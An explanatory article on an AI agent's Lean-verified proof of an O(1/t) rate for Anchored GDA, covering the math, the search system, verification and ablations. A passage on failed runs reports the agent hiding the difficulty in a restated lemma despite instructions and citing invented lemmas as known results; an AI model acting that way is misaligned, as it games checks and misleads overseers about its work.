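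‖G(z(t))‖ ≤ K√(t + γ) · E/(t + γ) + (Kγ/√(t + γ)) · D = K(E + γD)/√(t + γ).

Squaring both sides proves the theorem, with C = K²(E + γD)².

This formula also shows why the constant is so large. Surina and colleagues set E to the larger of 20γD and (1 + γ)‖d(1)‖. The bound on the distances implies that 20γD is always the larger, so E + γD = 21γD, of which 20γD comes from the bound on the steps. On L = xy, however, the steps contribute the smaller part. With γ = 2 and a starting distance of 1, the theorem bounds (t + 2)‖d(t)‖ by 178, but in the actual run it is 1.27 at t = 1 and soon falls below 1.

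Some of the excess in the constant C is easy to remove. In deriving their estimate for ε(t), Cai and Zheng prove that |ε(t)| is at most γ/(2(t + γ)(t + 1 + γ)), which is less than half the bound they later use. The sharper bound allows E = 4γD. For γ = 2, K = 1 and a starting distance of 1, this reduces C from about 35,000 to about 2,000, so the best possible value lies between 4 and about 2,000.

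### Why constants decide at p = 1/2

When p is above 1/2, the anchor eventually outweighs the error from straight steps for any K, so the three-step argument above also proves the 2019 theorem, including its rate, for any γ larger than 1.

At p = 1/2 the outcome depends on the constants. Suppose that for large t

β(t) ≈ b/t and K²α(t)² ≈ a/t,

for some constants a and b. The conditions that follow are a calculation from the published lemmas, repeated with general a and b. Neither Surina and colleagues nor Cai and Zheng state them in this form.

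In the recurrence for the distance to the solution, the factor in front of the old distance becomes about 1 − (b − 1.5a)/t. The distances stay bounded if

b > 1.5a.

In the recurrence for the steps, α(t+1)/α(t) is about 1 − 1/(2t), so A is about 1 − (b + 1/2)/t. Squaring A, adding a/t and taking the square root gives

q(t) ≈ 1 − (b + 1/2 − a/2)/t.

The steps shrink fast enough if the number in brackets is larger than 1:

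b + 1/2 − a/2 > 1.

The new schedule has a = 1 and b = γ. The condition on the distances becomes γ > 1.5, and the condition on the steps becomes γ > 1. The theorem's requirement that γ ≥ 2 is therefore a little stricter than necessary. The same argument works for γ between 1.5 and 2, with larger numbers in place of 12 and 20.

The 2019 formulas with p = 1/2 and γ = 2 have b = 1 and a = K²/4. By this argument, the distances stay bounded if K² < 8/3, or K below about 1.63, and the steps shrink fast enough if K < 2. So for small K, the old formulas already achieve O(1/t) at p = 1/2, the value that the 2019 theorem excludes. The argument fails for large K.

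Is that failure real, or only a weakness of the proof? For the condition on the distances, it is a weakness of the proof. Applying the triangle inequality before squaring, as in the recurrence for the steps, gives

‖z(t+1) − z*‖ ≤ √((1 − β)² + α²K²) ‖z(t) − z*‖ + β‖z(0) − z*‖,

which keeps the distances bounded whenever b > a/2. That is a weaker demand than the condition on the steps, so with this change the latter is the only one left.

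The condition on the steps, however, reflects how the algorithm behaves. On L = Kxy, the earlier factor for the squared distance between two points, (1 − β)² + K²α², is now about 1 − (2b − a)/t. The square of any displacement from the slowly moving solution of the anchored problem therefore shrinks like 1/t^(2b−a), which is faster than 1/t exactly when 2b − a > 1. This inequality is the condition on the steps in another form.

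The table applies both conditions to the new schedule and to the 2019 formulas with p = 1/2. All rows use γ = 2.

| Schedule | a | b | Is b > 1.5a? | b + 1/2 − a/2 (should exceed 1) | Squared gradient norm on L = Kxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, any K | 1 | 2 | yes | 2 | falls like 1/t |
| 2019, K = 1 | 0.25 | 1 | yes | 1.375 | falls like 1/t |
| 2019, K = 1.8 | 0.81 | 1 | no | 1.095 | falls like 1/t |
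| 2019, K = 2.5 | 1.56 | 1 | no | 0.72 | falls like 1/t^0.44 |
| 2019, K = 4 | 4 | 1 | no | −0.5 | grows |

In the row for K = 2.5, reducing the error tenfold takes about 190 times as many steps instead of ten times as many. A quick test might miss this because the algorithm still converges.

Dividing the old step size by K gives a = 1/4 and b = 1 for every K, and both conditions hold. So the 2019 formulas with p = 1/2, γ = 2 and this single change would also have reached O(1/t).

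### How the 2019 proof differs

The new proof and the earlier one by Ryu and colleagues both bound the distances first and then the lengths of the steps, but they differ in how they handle the errors that straight steps introduce. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the new proof as a move from differential equations to a recurrence in discrete time. This overstates the contrast, because Ryu and colleagues used the differential equation only as a guide and proved their theorem for the actual algorithm.

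In continuous time, Ryu and colleagues' argument comes down to one quantity,

V(s) = s²‖dz/ds‖² − γ‖z(s) − z(0)‖².

The quantity starts at zero and never increases, which gives the bound on the speed described earlier. Mathematicians call such a quantity a Lyapunov function. Lyapunov functions are usually positive and act like an energy that decreases over time, but this one is never positive, and Ryu and colleagues wrote that they were unsure whether it has a useful physical interpretation.

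The proof that V never increases uses monotonicity but not the Lipschitz constant. Over a short time h, the inner product between the change in G and the movement of the point is of order h². The actual algorithm also has a term with the squared change in G multiplied by the square of the step size, which is of order h⁴. As the steps shrink to zero, only the inner product remains. The differential equation therefore has no term like α²K², so one cannot see from it that K could matter.

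For the actual algorithm, Ryu and colleagues compared the squared lengths of consecutive steps. This produces an extra term,

‖z(t+1) − 2z(t) + z(t−1)‖²,

which corresponds to the square of the acceleration and has no counterpart in their continuous-time argument. They bounded it mainly by a multiple of K²/t^(2p) times the squared length of the previous step. Against it stands a surplus shrinkage of order (γ − 1)(1 − p)/t. For p above 1/2 the surplus eventually wins. They then discarded it, multiplied the inequality by t(t + 1) and added up all the steps.

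In the same calculation at p = 1/2 with γ = 2, the surplus outweighs the acceleration term only if K is below about 0.8, while the new recurrence for the steps works for any K below 2 with the same formulas. The recurrence allows a larger K because Surina and colleagues never estimate the acceleration separately. They square A d(t) and the change in G together, so monotonicity removes the cross term and leaves only α²K²‖d(t)‖².

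The other loss occurs in the sum. One of the leftover terms is of order 1/t^(2+2p), and multiplying it by t(t + 1) makes it of order 1/t^(2p). For p above 1/2, these terms have a finite sum. At p = 1/2, they add up to a multiple of log t, and the final bound would be of order (log t)/t even for small K. Surina and colleagues avoid the logarithm by keeping the surplus that the 2019 proof discards. In their recurrence, this surplus is the 0.15 by which 1.15 exceeds 1.

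## How the agent searched, and what Lean checked

The search for the new schedule started from a Lean file that people at Google DeepMind had prepared. Such an input file contains the theorem statement and the definitions it needs, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean accepts this placeholder for any missing proof, so a file with gaps can still compile. Tsoukalas and colleagues call such a file a proof sketch. AlphaProof Nexus succeeds when it returns the theorem with a complete proof and no "sorry" left.

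The agent may edit only the parts of the file that the user has marked. Inside an EVOLVE-BLOCK it can add definitions, auxiliary lemmas and proof steps. An EVOLVE-VALUE block encloses an expression, such as a parameter, that the agent may replace. For Anchored GDA, Tsoukalas and colleagues put the schedule inside an EVOLVE-VALUE block, so the agent had to find formulas for α(t) and β(t) and prove that they give the rate O(1/t).

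### A theorem with a blank in it

For a yes-or-no question, the block leaves the answer for the agent to fill in. As *OEIS OPEN* (Adamczewski, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, explains, the target theorem is an equivalence between a truth value and the conjecture. Proving the equivalence proves the conjecture if the agent entered True and disproves it if the agent entered False. In Erdős problem #125, for example, the question is whether a certain set of whole numbers has positive lower density, and the agent replaced the default value with False.

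A schedule leaves far more options than a True or False answer, and the theorem can be true for some schedules and false for others. The 2019 formulas with p = 1/2 fail on L = Kxy when K is large. If the theorem statement had fixed those formulas and included the O(1/t) rate for every K, it would have been false, and no search could have proved it. Because the schedule was left free, nobody had to guess the right constants in advance. This freedom also makes the result harder to classify as a proof or a construction. The published accounts do not mention whether the team first tried a fixed schedule, or which formulas were in the block at the start.

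A blank can also be filled with a worthless answer. The documentation of Google DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures*, the public collection of Lean statements from which the Erdős problems came, gives an example. If the question is which natural numbers have some property P, the answer "the set of natural numbers with property P" is correct and easy to prove, but it solves nothing. The documentation leaves people to judge whether an answer is mathematically meaningful.

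For Anchored GDA, the required bound already excludes the schedule where α(t) is always zero. Under that schedule, the point never leaves z(0) and the error never changes, so t‖G(z(t))‖² grows without limit unless the starting point was a solution. The statement excludes other useless answers only if it introduces its variables in the right order.

If the constant C could depend on t, every schedule would pass, even that of plain GDA as it spirals outwards, because one could set C = t‖G(z(t))‖² at each step. If the schedule could depend on L, it could be tailored to one problem and be of no use for others. For L = xy, a schedule with α(0) = α(1) = 1, β(1) = 2 and β zero from then on takes the starting point (1, 0) to (1, 1) and then to exactly (0, 0), where it stays. The same schedule reaches the solution in two steps from any other starting point.

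The theorem as Surina and colleagues state it has neither defect. Its schedule contains only K, γ and t, so the same formulas apply to every L with the same Lipschitz constant. A single C also works for all t. A Lean expression can refer only to variables in scope where it appears, so whoever places the EVOLVE-VALUE block decides what the schedule may depend on. DeepMind's public repository alphaproof-nexus-results contains the Lean proof, in LastIterateConvergence.lean.

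### Writing and repairing sketches

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four versions of the agent, (A) to (D), and used the full-featured one, (D), for the Anchored GDA theorem. Agent (D) runs several prover subagents at once, ten in the tests on Erdős problems. Each subagent is a session with Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they all share a database of sketches.

At the start of each episode, a controller program picks one sketch for the subagent to continue and two others as inspiration. The prompt contains the Lean code, a plan in ordinary language, and a record of the gaps that earlier attempts could and could not close. The controller also adds a randomly chosen instruction, such as to break the open goals into smaller ones or to try a new approach. This keeps the subagents from all pursuing the same idea.

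The subagent then edits the sketch by search and replace, up to 90 times per episode. Lean compiles the file after each edit and returns any error message, which the model can use when making the next edit.

A sketch for Anchored GDA could contain two lemmas, one that the points stay near the solution and another that the steps shrink like 1/t, with "sorry" in place of each proof. A complete derivation of the convergence rate from the two lemmas would follow. If this file compiles, Lean has confirmed that the theorem follows from the lemmas, even though nobody knows yet whether the lemmas are true.

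The subagent can call AlphaProof up to five times per episode to fill such gaps. AlphaProof is an older DeepMind system that proves statements in Lean at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Nature Asia, it was trained by reinforcement learning on 80 million statements translated automatically into Lean. It searches a tree of possible proof steps, and within AlphaProof Nexus this search is small, typically 400 simulations per gap.

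AlphaProof can return a proof, a disproof (a proof that the claim in the gap is false), or a message that it has failed. A proof goes straight into the sketch. The database stores both proofs and disproofs, so AlphaProof does not have to start again if another subagent later reaches exactly the same gap.

Disproofs can be especially helpful when the statement contains a free value. As an invented example, suppose a sketch used α(t) = 1/√(t + 2) and β(t) = 2/(t + 2), with no K in the step size. The induction that keeps the points near the solution needs

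−11β(t) + 18α(t)²K² + 2β(t)² ≤ 0.

At t = 0 with K = 2, the left side is 27. A disproof of the inequality would show that this argument cannot work with this schedule, and the subagent could then fix both the argument and the schedule by dividing the step size by K. With an ordinary theorem, it could have changed only the argument. The actual run may have gone quite differently, since neither DeepMind paper describes the run's intermediate sketches.

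### Choosing which sketch to continue

Most sketches still have gaps when an episode ends. Lean can detect that a proof is incomplete, but it cannot rank incomplete proofs by how promising they are. Evolutionary search, which agent (D) borrows from DeepMind's earlier system AlphaEvolve, needs such a ranking to select which sketches to build on.

Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore use a cheaper language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, as a judge that ranks seven sketches at a time. Its prompt puts the most weight on whether the strategy could work for the full theorem, then on the quality of the gaps. A gap is acceptable if it leaves out a routine technical step rather than the central idea of the proof. A sketch with acceptable gaps should rank above one with no gaps but a dead-end strategy, even if AlphaProof has failed to close those gaps.

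The rankings are then converted into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Each sketch has an estimated strength λ, and its score is

Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ.

In the statistical model, a sketch's chance of coming first in a group is its strength λ divided by the sum of the λs in the group. A sketch that leads another by 400 points is ten times as strong, so it should win ten out of eleven direct comparisons between them.

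If the controller always picked the sketch with the highest score, the whole search could get stuck on one attractive but hopeless idea. It uses a rule called P-UCB instead. Among the 64 sketches with the highest Elo scores, it picks the one with the largest value of

q + 0.2√V/(v + 1).

Here q is the sketch's Elo score rescaled to between 0 and 1, v is the number of times the controller has already picked that sketch, and V is the total number of picks among the 64. After 100 total picks, a sketch with the top rating, q = 1, that has been picked 19 times scores 1 + 2/20 = 1.1. A sketch with q = 0.3 that has been picked only once scores 0.3 + 2/2 = 1.3, so the controller picks it first.

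The search ends when some sketch has no gaps left or the budget runs out. For each Erdős problem, the limit was 3,000 episodes.

### What the final check covers

A file without "sorry" might still fail to prove the intended theorem, because the agent could have changed the statement or added an axiom that makes it easy to prove. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore pass every finished proof through SafeVerify, an open-source checker.

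Adamczewski, who also used SafeVerify, describes it in more detail. It runs the compiled proof through Lean's kernel again, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid, because Lean code can insert statements into a file without sending them through the kernel. SafeVerify also compares the result with a separate copy of the target. The theorem must have the same name and content, and the definitions it depends on must be unchanged. SafeVerify allows only Lean's three standard axioms, so it rejects a file with a remaining "sorry", which counts as a fourth.

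When a statement contains an EVOLVE-VALUE block, the agent may change that block, but everything outside the marked parts must stay the same. A valid result is therefore a proof of the original statement with the agent's value filled in.

Users still have to trust the kernel, SafeVerify, and the barriers that keep the agent from tampering with either. As a test, Adamczewski rechecked one model's solutions to 492 conjectures with an independent tool, Comparator. SafeVerify had accepted 147. Comparator rejected the solutions to five of these conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two others for which SafeVerify had run out of resources, bringing the total to 144.

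Confidence in the Anchored GDA result depends little on SafeVerify, because the proof is short enough to check by hand and no step in Cai and Zheng's written proof relies on the Lean file.

Strict checking may have been more valuable during the search. When Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated sketches for a sample of problems that the agent had failed to solve, they found two common faults. Often the agent had moved the whole difficulty into a single helper lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words and had "sorry" for a proof. It did this even when explicitly told not to. Other sketches depended on invented lemmas that the agent described as known results from the literature. Both faults left a visible gap in Lean, whereas a reader might have missed either one in an ordinary written proof.

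### When the statement is wrong

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement expresses the intended question. A mismatch between the statement and the question is called a misformalization, and two of the nine Erdős problems the agent solved had one at first.

Both involved the word "density". The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the share of the numbers up to N that belong to the set. This limit may not exist. For example, the share of numbers whose first digit is 1 is 1/9 at N = 999 and about 5/9 at N = 1,999, and it keeps swinging between these two values as N grows. This set has no natural density, but it has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, so whether it has "positive density" depends on which kind of density one means.

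Problem #125 concerns numbers of the form a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only those digits in base 4. Problem #741(i) is about splitting a set into two parts while preserving a density condition. The Lean statements of both problems originally used natural density, and the agent found valid proofs for them, but these statements did not match the intended problems. After the statements were changed to use lower density in #125 and upper density in #741(i), the agent solved both problems again.

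The correction made a negative answer to #125 harder to prove. A set with lower density zero cannot have a positive natural density, but the converse fails, because a set can have a positive lower density and no natural density, as the example with first digits shows. A proof that A + B has no positive natural density could therefore have left the intended question open.

Something similar happened with a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that the intended problem was about complex-valued ones. People did more of the work in this case. A numerical search found a candidate counterexample to the intended version, the team formalized the claim that it was a counterexample, and the agent proved the claim.

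Formalized statements of famous conjectures can be faulty too. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a prover built at Meta on open problems from the Formal Conjectures collection. The Poincaré conjecture was proved long ago, but the prover produced a short disproof of the Lean version, which had left out a hypothesis. The collection's maintainers at Google DeepMind acknowledge the risk of such errors. They rely on human reviewers and plan to use AlphaProof to look for them.

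The risk seems smaller for the Anchored GDA theorem. Its assumptions are standard, and examples such as L = xy satisfy all of them, so the theorem is not vacuously true. A mistake in the Lean statement would not invalidate the theorem in the written papers.

A correct proof of a correct statement may also be less new or less important than it looks. For example, the agent solved both parts of Erdős problem #12 that it attempted. The problem dates from 1970, and several mathematicians had made partial progress on it. After Tsoukalas and colleagues shared the solutions, it emerged that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would also have answered the questions. Lean cannot detect this or measure how much anyone cared about a problem. Adamczewski found that for 47% of the 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), the sequence's entry lists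 no links or references.

### What "autonomously" means here

Surina and colleagues write that an AI system discovered the result "autonomously". This fairly describes the step from the Lean file to the finished proof, since neither paper mentions human intervention there. Tsoukalas and colleagues do describe the human help with Green's problem.

Before the run started, however, people chose the question and wrote it in Lean. They kept the 2019 form of the algorithm, with one gradient per step, and set the target at O(1/t). If the best possible rate had been (log t)/t, the agent would have been trying to prove a false theorem. They also let the schedule vary instead of fixing it to the old formulas, which hinted that those formulas might be part of the problem.

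The published credits partly identify these people, but they cover all the projects in the paper together. Two of the five researchers credited with identifying problems and validating solutions, Arun Suggala and George Tsoukalas, also co-wrote the Anchored GDA preprint. Tsoukalas is also credited with writing problems in Lean, as are three of his coauthors on the preprint, Anja Surina, Francisco Ruiz and Swarat Chaudhuri. The same group thus seems to have selected the problem, formalized it and checked the answer, which makes the outside work of Cai and Zheng more valuable as a test.

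Gergely Bérczi, the first research mathematician to use the system, also chose problems. Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems* describes similar work by Bérczi, who found suitable problems, validated solutions and helped turn Lean proofs into readable ones. Bérczi is not an author of the Anchored GDA preprint.

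Surina and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also runs the prover subagents, to help translate the Lean proof into ordinary mathematical language for the preprint and to improve the presentation.

The May paper describes this run in one paragraph, and the supplement adds only references to the preprint and the Lean file. Neither gives the cost, the running time or the number of attempts. An input to AlphaProof Nexus can also include background material in ordinary language or extra results in Lean, and the paper does not specify whether this one did. A proof idea or a suggested form for the schedule would have made the task much easier.

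It is also unclear how many other optimization problems the team tried. The paper gives the number of attempts and successes for the Erdős problems and the OEIS conjectures, and it reports that the agent solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry. For optimization it reports only a single success, so nobody outside the team can estimate a success rate.

The often-quoted cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem refers to the Erdős problems, as does Aarhus University's statement that the system worked for "hours or days". The dollar figure excludes the money spent on the 344 Erdős problems the agent failed to solve.

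### Whether the full agent was necessary

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see which ones matter. The basic agent (A) uses the same language model and gets the same error messages from Lean, but has no AlphaProof, no ratings and no shared database. Each subagent works alone on its own file. If an episode ends with gaps, the subagent writes what it learned as a comment in the file and starts the next episode from there. Agent (B) adds AlphaProof to this loop, while agent (C) adds the shared database and the ratings.

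Tsoukalas and colleagues tested all four agents on the nine Erdős problems that agent (D) had solved. The basic agent also solved all nine. It had 100 separate attempts at each problem, whereas agent (D) had ten attempts with ten subagents each. On #125 and #138, agent (D) was two to five times cheaper than the simpler agents (A) and (B). On the other problems in the main comparison, it was about half as cost-efficient. These figures exclude the cost of AlphaProof, which they put at about $60 per problem.

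The test included only problems that agent (D) had already solved, which favoured agent (D) and makes the basic agent's nine out of nine more impressive. The test does not show how the basic agent would have done on all 353 problems. On a smaller budget it might have missed some of the nine, and it might have solved others that agent (D) had missed.

The quality of the language model made a larger difference. When Tsoukalas and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models, the basic agent solved none of the nine problems. AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The shared database helped only when there were several subagents; with just one, the full system did worse than the basic agent. The team had chosen the more complex design because simple loops performed poorly on competition problems at the time, and it attributes their improvement since then partly to better language models.

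Later work has strengthened the case for simple loops. In August 2026, Adamczewski gave newer language models a few basic tools and a budget of $50 per conjecture, and ran them on the 492 OEIS conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 147 (30%), compared with 44 (9%) for AlphaProof Nexus. GPT-5.5 solved 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 22%. The average cost per solved conjecture was between $6 and $10, and the Nexus team told Adamczewski that theirs had been about $10. Neither access to the mathematical literature nor a more complicated agent improved the results on a sample of 100 conjectures.

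The gap between 147 and 44 is hard to attribute to the simpler design alone. GPT-5.5 came out two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months after it. The counts also aren't directly comparable, because Tsoukalas and colleagues reviewed their 44 by hand to confirm that the statements were correct and the results new, while Adamczewski used the Lean statements as they were and expects that some are wrong.

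Moalla and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in October 2026. Their simple loop, h1, used the same language model as AlphaProof Nexus. It also had tools for searching Lean's mathematical library and testing proof fragments, and the model could not give up before its budget ran out. The results on five of the Erdős problems were as follows.

| System, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Solve rate | Mean cost per success |
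|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Basic Nexus agent (A), three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Full Nexus agent (D) | 76% | $317 |

These costs leave out searches that never found a proof. When Moalla and colleagues included h1's failures, its average cost rose to $138, still less than half of the full agent's average without failures. The exception was #125, which is not in the table. All sixteen of h1's attempts at it ended with Lean timing out, while the full agent solved it in some runs. The full agent's extra components thus appear to help on at least one hard problem.

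Neither comparison includes the Anchored GDA theorem, and the DeepMind paper reports no ablation for it. The theorem's proof splits into short inequalities, and Tsoukalas and colleagues note that their agents do best in areas where problems often split into manageable pieces. A basic agent might well have found the proof too, if someone had left the schedule free.

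## Whether it is a proof or a construction

The Anchored GDA result is a proof of a general theorem, and the theorem contains an object that the agent had to construct, the schedule. Written out in full, the theorem has this form:

For every K > 0, there is a schedule α(t), β(t) that guarantees ‖G(z(t))‖² ≤ C/t for all t ≥ 1, for every monotone G with Lipschitz constant K and at least one zero, and from every starting point z(0). The same schedule applies to all such G and z(0), but the constant C may depend on both.

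A "there is" statement can be proved by exhibiting an object that makes it true, which logicians call a witness. Here the witness is the schedule given by Surina and colleagues' formulas for α(t) and β(t). Everything after "such that" is a claim about this witness. The claim covers infinitely many problems, starting points and steps, so nobody can verify it case by case.

The constant C is also a witness, but users don't need its value to run the algorithm. Its formula contains the distance from the starting point to a solution, which users don't know until they have solved the problem. The update uses only the schedule, which requires only K and a choice of γ.

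The statement also introduces K before the schedule, so the schedule may depend on K. In the 2019 theorem, a single schedule that doesn't depend on K works for every K, though at a rate slower than 1/t. No schedule with the new powers of t can achieve the 1/t rate for every K. If α(t) is close to c/√t and β(t) is close to b/t for large t, then by the earlier calculation for L = Kxy, the error shrinks more slowly than 1/t, or grows, whenever 2b − c²K² is less than 1. For any fixed b and c, this happens once K is large enough.

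### Existence with and without an example

An existence proof is constructive if it produces the object or gives a method for finding it. A non-constructive proof shows only that the object must exist. (Constructivism, a school in the philosophy of mathematics, rejects proofs of the non-constructive sort.)

A textbook proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 raised to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives an example, because the result is √2 squared, which is 2. The proof doesn't establish which case holds.

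A proof for Anchored GDA could similarly have shown that at least one of two schedules reaches O(1/t) without determining which one. Surina and colleagues' proof is constructive, because it gives explicit formulas and shows that they work.

Lean would also have accepted a non-constructive answer, so the EVOLVE-VALUE block did not require the agent to find a formula. One of Lean's three standard axioms, the axiom of choice, lets a file refer to "some schedule with the required property, if there is one" without giving a formula. If the agent had proved indirectly that a suitable schedule exists, it could have put such an expression in the block.

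### What one has to check

Mathematical results found by computer differ in what someone has to check before believing them.

Sometimes the object is already known, and the new result is a proof that it has some property. Cai and Zheng's extension to problems with constraints is close to this case, because it makes a new claim about the same schedule as before.

In other cases the result is a finite object that a computer can check directly. For example, if the numbers from 1 to 8 are coloured red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue, no three equally spaced numbers have the same colour. A computer can confirm this by checking the twelve equally spaced triples, however the colouring was found. Google DeepMind's earlier systems FunSearch and AlphaEvolve found many such objects.

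The new schedule is a one-line formula, but the claim about it covers infinitely many cases. Running it on one problem for 1,000 steps doesn't check later steps or other problems. Even a bound that covers all problems may hold only for a particular number of steps. Suh, Yoon and colleagues write in *Peppy* that existing tools can compute numerical convergence bounds for algorithms of this type, but that turning these into proofs that hold for any number of steps remains a complex manual task. They built an AI-assisted workflow to help with it.

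### Taking away the proof or the schedule

If the agent had returned the schedule without a proof, no number of test runs could have established the theorem, even if the formulas looked plausible and the algorithm converged every time. Without a value for C, the runs could not have refuted it either, because any finite set of runs satisfies the bound if C is large enough. Even plain GDA satisfies it over the 1,000 steps of the earlier example, where the error grows about 21,000-fold. If the error starts at 1, C = 21 million is enough for all those steps.

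Once someone names a value for C, a run can refute the claim but can't confirm it. With K = 1, γ = 2 and a starting distance of 1, the run on L = xy rules out C = 3 within 100 steps, because t‖G(z(t))‖² has reached 3.9 by then. No run could show that C = 35,000 is enough for every problem with these values.

If the agent had instead proved that a suitable schedule exists without giving one, it would have fully answered the question in the preprint. But a user would have had no schedule to run, and could not have found the right one by trying candidates, for the reason just given.

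An existence proof is therefore enough to answer the theoretical question, but a user needs the schedule itself and the proof as a reason to trust it.

### Two Erdős problems for comparison

The agent's solution to Erdős problem #741(ii) has much the same logical form, but there the construction does most of the work. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers from which one can make every whole number by adding two members, with 0 also allowed as a summand. Is there such a set A with the following property? However one splits A into two parts, the sums of two members of the first part and the sums of two members of the second cannot both have bounded gaps. (Gaps are bounded if none is longer than some fixed length.)

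The answer is yes, and Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the set that the agent found. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with P = 100^k, the set omits the numbers from about 5.5P to 11P + k, except 10P. For k = 2, it omits everything from 55,000 to 110,002 except 100,000.

One can still make every number. A removed number in the lower part of the range is the sum of two nearly equal numbers below the range. A removed number in the upper part is 10P plus a small number.

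If two members of A add up to one of the k + 1 numbers from 11P to 11P + k, the larger must be at least 5.5P, and the only member of A in that range is 10P. When A is split in two, only one part contains 10P. The other part can't produce any of these k + 1 numbers, so its sums have a gap at least that long. This happens for every k, so the sums of at least one part have gaps that grow without limit.

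Once someone has written down the set, the rest of the proof takes a few lines. With Anchored GDA, a reader with the schedule still needs the bounds on the distances and the steps to know that the schedule works.

Erdős problem #138 lies at the other extreme. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N such that, however one colours the numbers from 1 to N with two colours, some k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. The colouring of 1 to 8 above shows that W(3) is at least 9, and it is in fact exactly 9. In the variant that the agent solved, the question is whether the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) tends to infinity. The agent proved that

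W(k + 1) ≥ W(k) + k,

so it does. The definition fixes the numbers W(k), so there was nothing to choose except the answer, yes or no.

The proof nevertheless contains a construction. It starts with a colouring of the numbers from 1 to W(k) − 1 in which no k equally spaced numbers share a colour. It then adds k more numbers, one at a time. Each new number becomes red unless that would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, in which case it becomes blue.

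This rule could fail only if some new number n would complete both a red sequence with spacing r and a blue one with spacing s. Each sequence already has k terms, and at least one of those terms must be a recently added number, because the original colouring contains no such sequence. That limits r and s to at most k − 1. Then n − rs belongs to both sequences, s steps back along the red one and r steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

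The colouring is only a tool in the proof and does not appear in the theorem. The proof doesn't give the colouring explicitly, because it starts from a colouring that must exist by the definition of W(k), and nobody knows how to write one down for large k.

Anchored GDA has features of both problems. Its theorem includes an explicit witness, as in #741(ii), but most of the proof is argument rather than construction, as in #138.

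### How much was left to construct

Google DeepMind's two papers emphasize different parts of the result. The abstract of the April preprint does not mention a new schedule, and its note on the AI's contribution credits the agent with discovering the proof. In May, Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote that the agent had improved the bound "by discovering a novel algorithmic parameter schedule" and that it "did not merely verify a fixed algorithm".

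The schedule deserves emphasis, since no proof could have made the 2019 formulas work at p = 1/2 for large K without changing them.

But there was not much left to choose. Suppose that α(t) is proportional to 1/t^p and β(t) to 1/t^q. A rough calculation for L = Kxy, which neither DeepMind paper contains, shows what a rate of 1/t requires:

- The anchor shifts the solution, and the resulting squared gradient norm is about (β(t)/α(t))², which is of order 1/t^(2q−2p). For this to shrink at least as fast as 1/t, we need q ≥ p + 1/2.
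- The anchor's inward pull, of order 1/t^q, must keep up with the outward drift, of order 1/t^(2p). This requires q ≤ 2p.
- The anchor weights must add up to infinity, since otherwise the initial displacement never dies out. This requires q ≤ 1.

The condition q ≥ p + 1/2 gives p ≤ 1/2 when combined with q ≤ 1, and p ≥ 1/2 when combined with q ≤ 2p. So the only possibility is p = 1/2 and q = 1, the powers at the edge of the 2019 theorem.

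That leaves the constants b and c. On L = Kxy, any pair with 2b − c²K² > 1 gives the right rate, so there are many correct choices. The obvious way to satisfy this condition for every K is to make c proportional to 1/K. Dividing the step size by the Lipschitz constant is standard in optimization, and Ryu and colleagues did so elsewhere in their 2019 paper, choosing a step size of 1/(8K) for optimistic GDA.

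A specialist who suspected that O(1/t) was possible could therefore have guessed a suitable schedule from the simplest example. They would still have had to prove that it works for every monotone G, and the 2019 argument is not enough for that because it loses a logarithmic factor at p = 1/2. So the result is better described as mainly a proof.

This assessment benefits from hindsight, and it may undervalue the work of searching for the schedule and the proof together. The exact formulas suit the proof well because α(t)²K² and β(t) both have the denominator t + γ, which reduces the condition for bounded distances to an inequality that is linear in t. Another schedule with the same rate could have made the algebra much messier, and perhaps too hard for the agent to finish.

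The agent's criterion for success is another reason to call the result a proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve searches for programs that score well on a numerical measure, while their agents search for proofs that pass a yes-or-no check. A schedule that only performed well in test runs would not have counted as a solution.

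## Earlier AI searches for mathematical constructions

Google DeepMind had already built two systems that score mathematical objects with a numerical test. FunSearch appeared in *Nature* in December 2023, and AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. In both, a language model writes variations on a computer program, and an evaluator, usually ordinary code, runs each variation and scores its output. The system keeps the highest-scoring programs, and the model varies those in the next round.

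### FunSearch and cap sets

FunSearch's best-known result concerns a problem that can be explained with the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature takes one of three values. Three cards form a "set" if, in every feature, they are all alike or all different. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a cap set. With four features, the largest cap set has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same problem with any number n of features, where there are 3ⁿ cards.

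With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) reported one with 512 cards in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The language model wrote only a short function that decided the order of the cards. A fixed program then went through all the cards in that order and added each one that didn't complete a set. Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch's results as the first discoveries on open mathematical problems made with large language models.

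A computer can verify the result without relying on the language model. Any two cards determine the single card that would complete a set with them, so the computer can check all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third card is never among the 512. This check doesn't show that the record of 512 is the maximum size of a cap set, which would require proving that every possible collection of 513 cards contains a set.

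### AlphaEvolve

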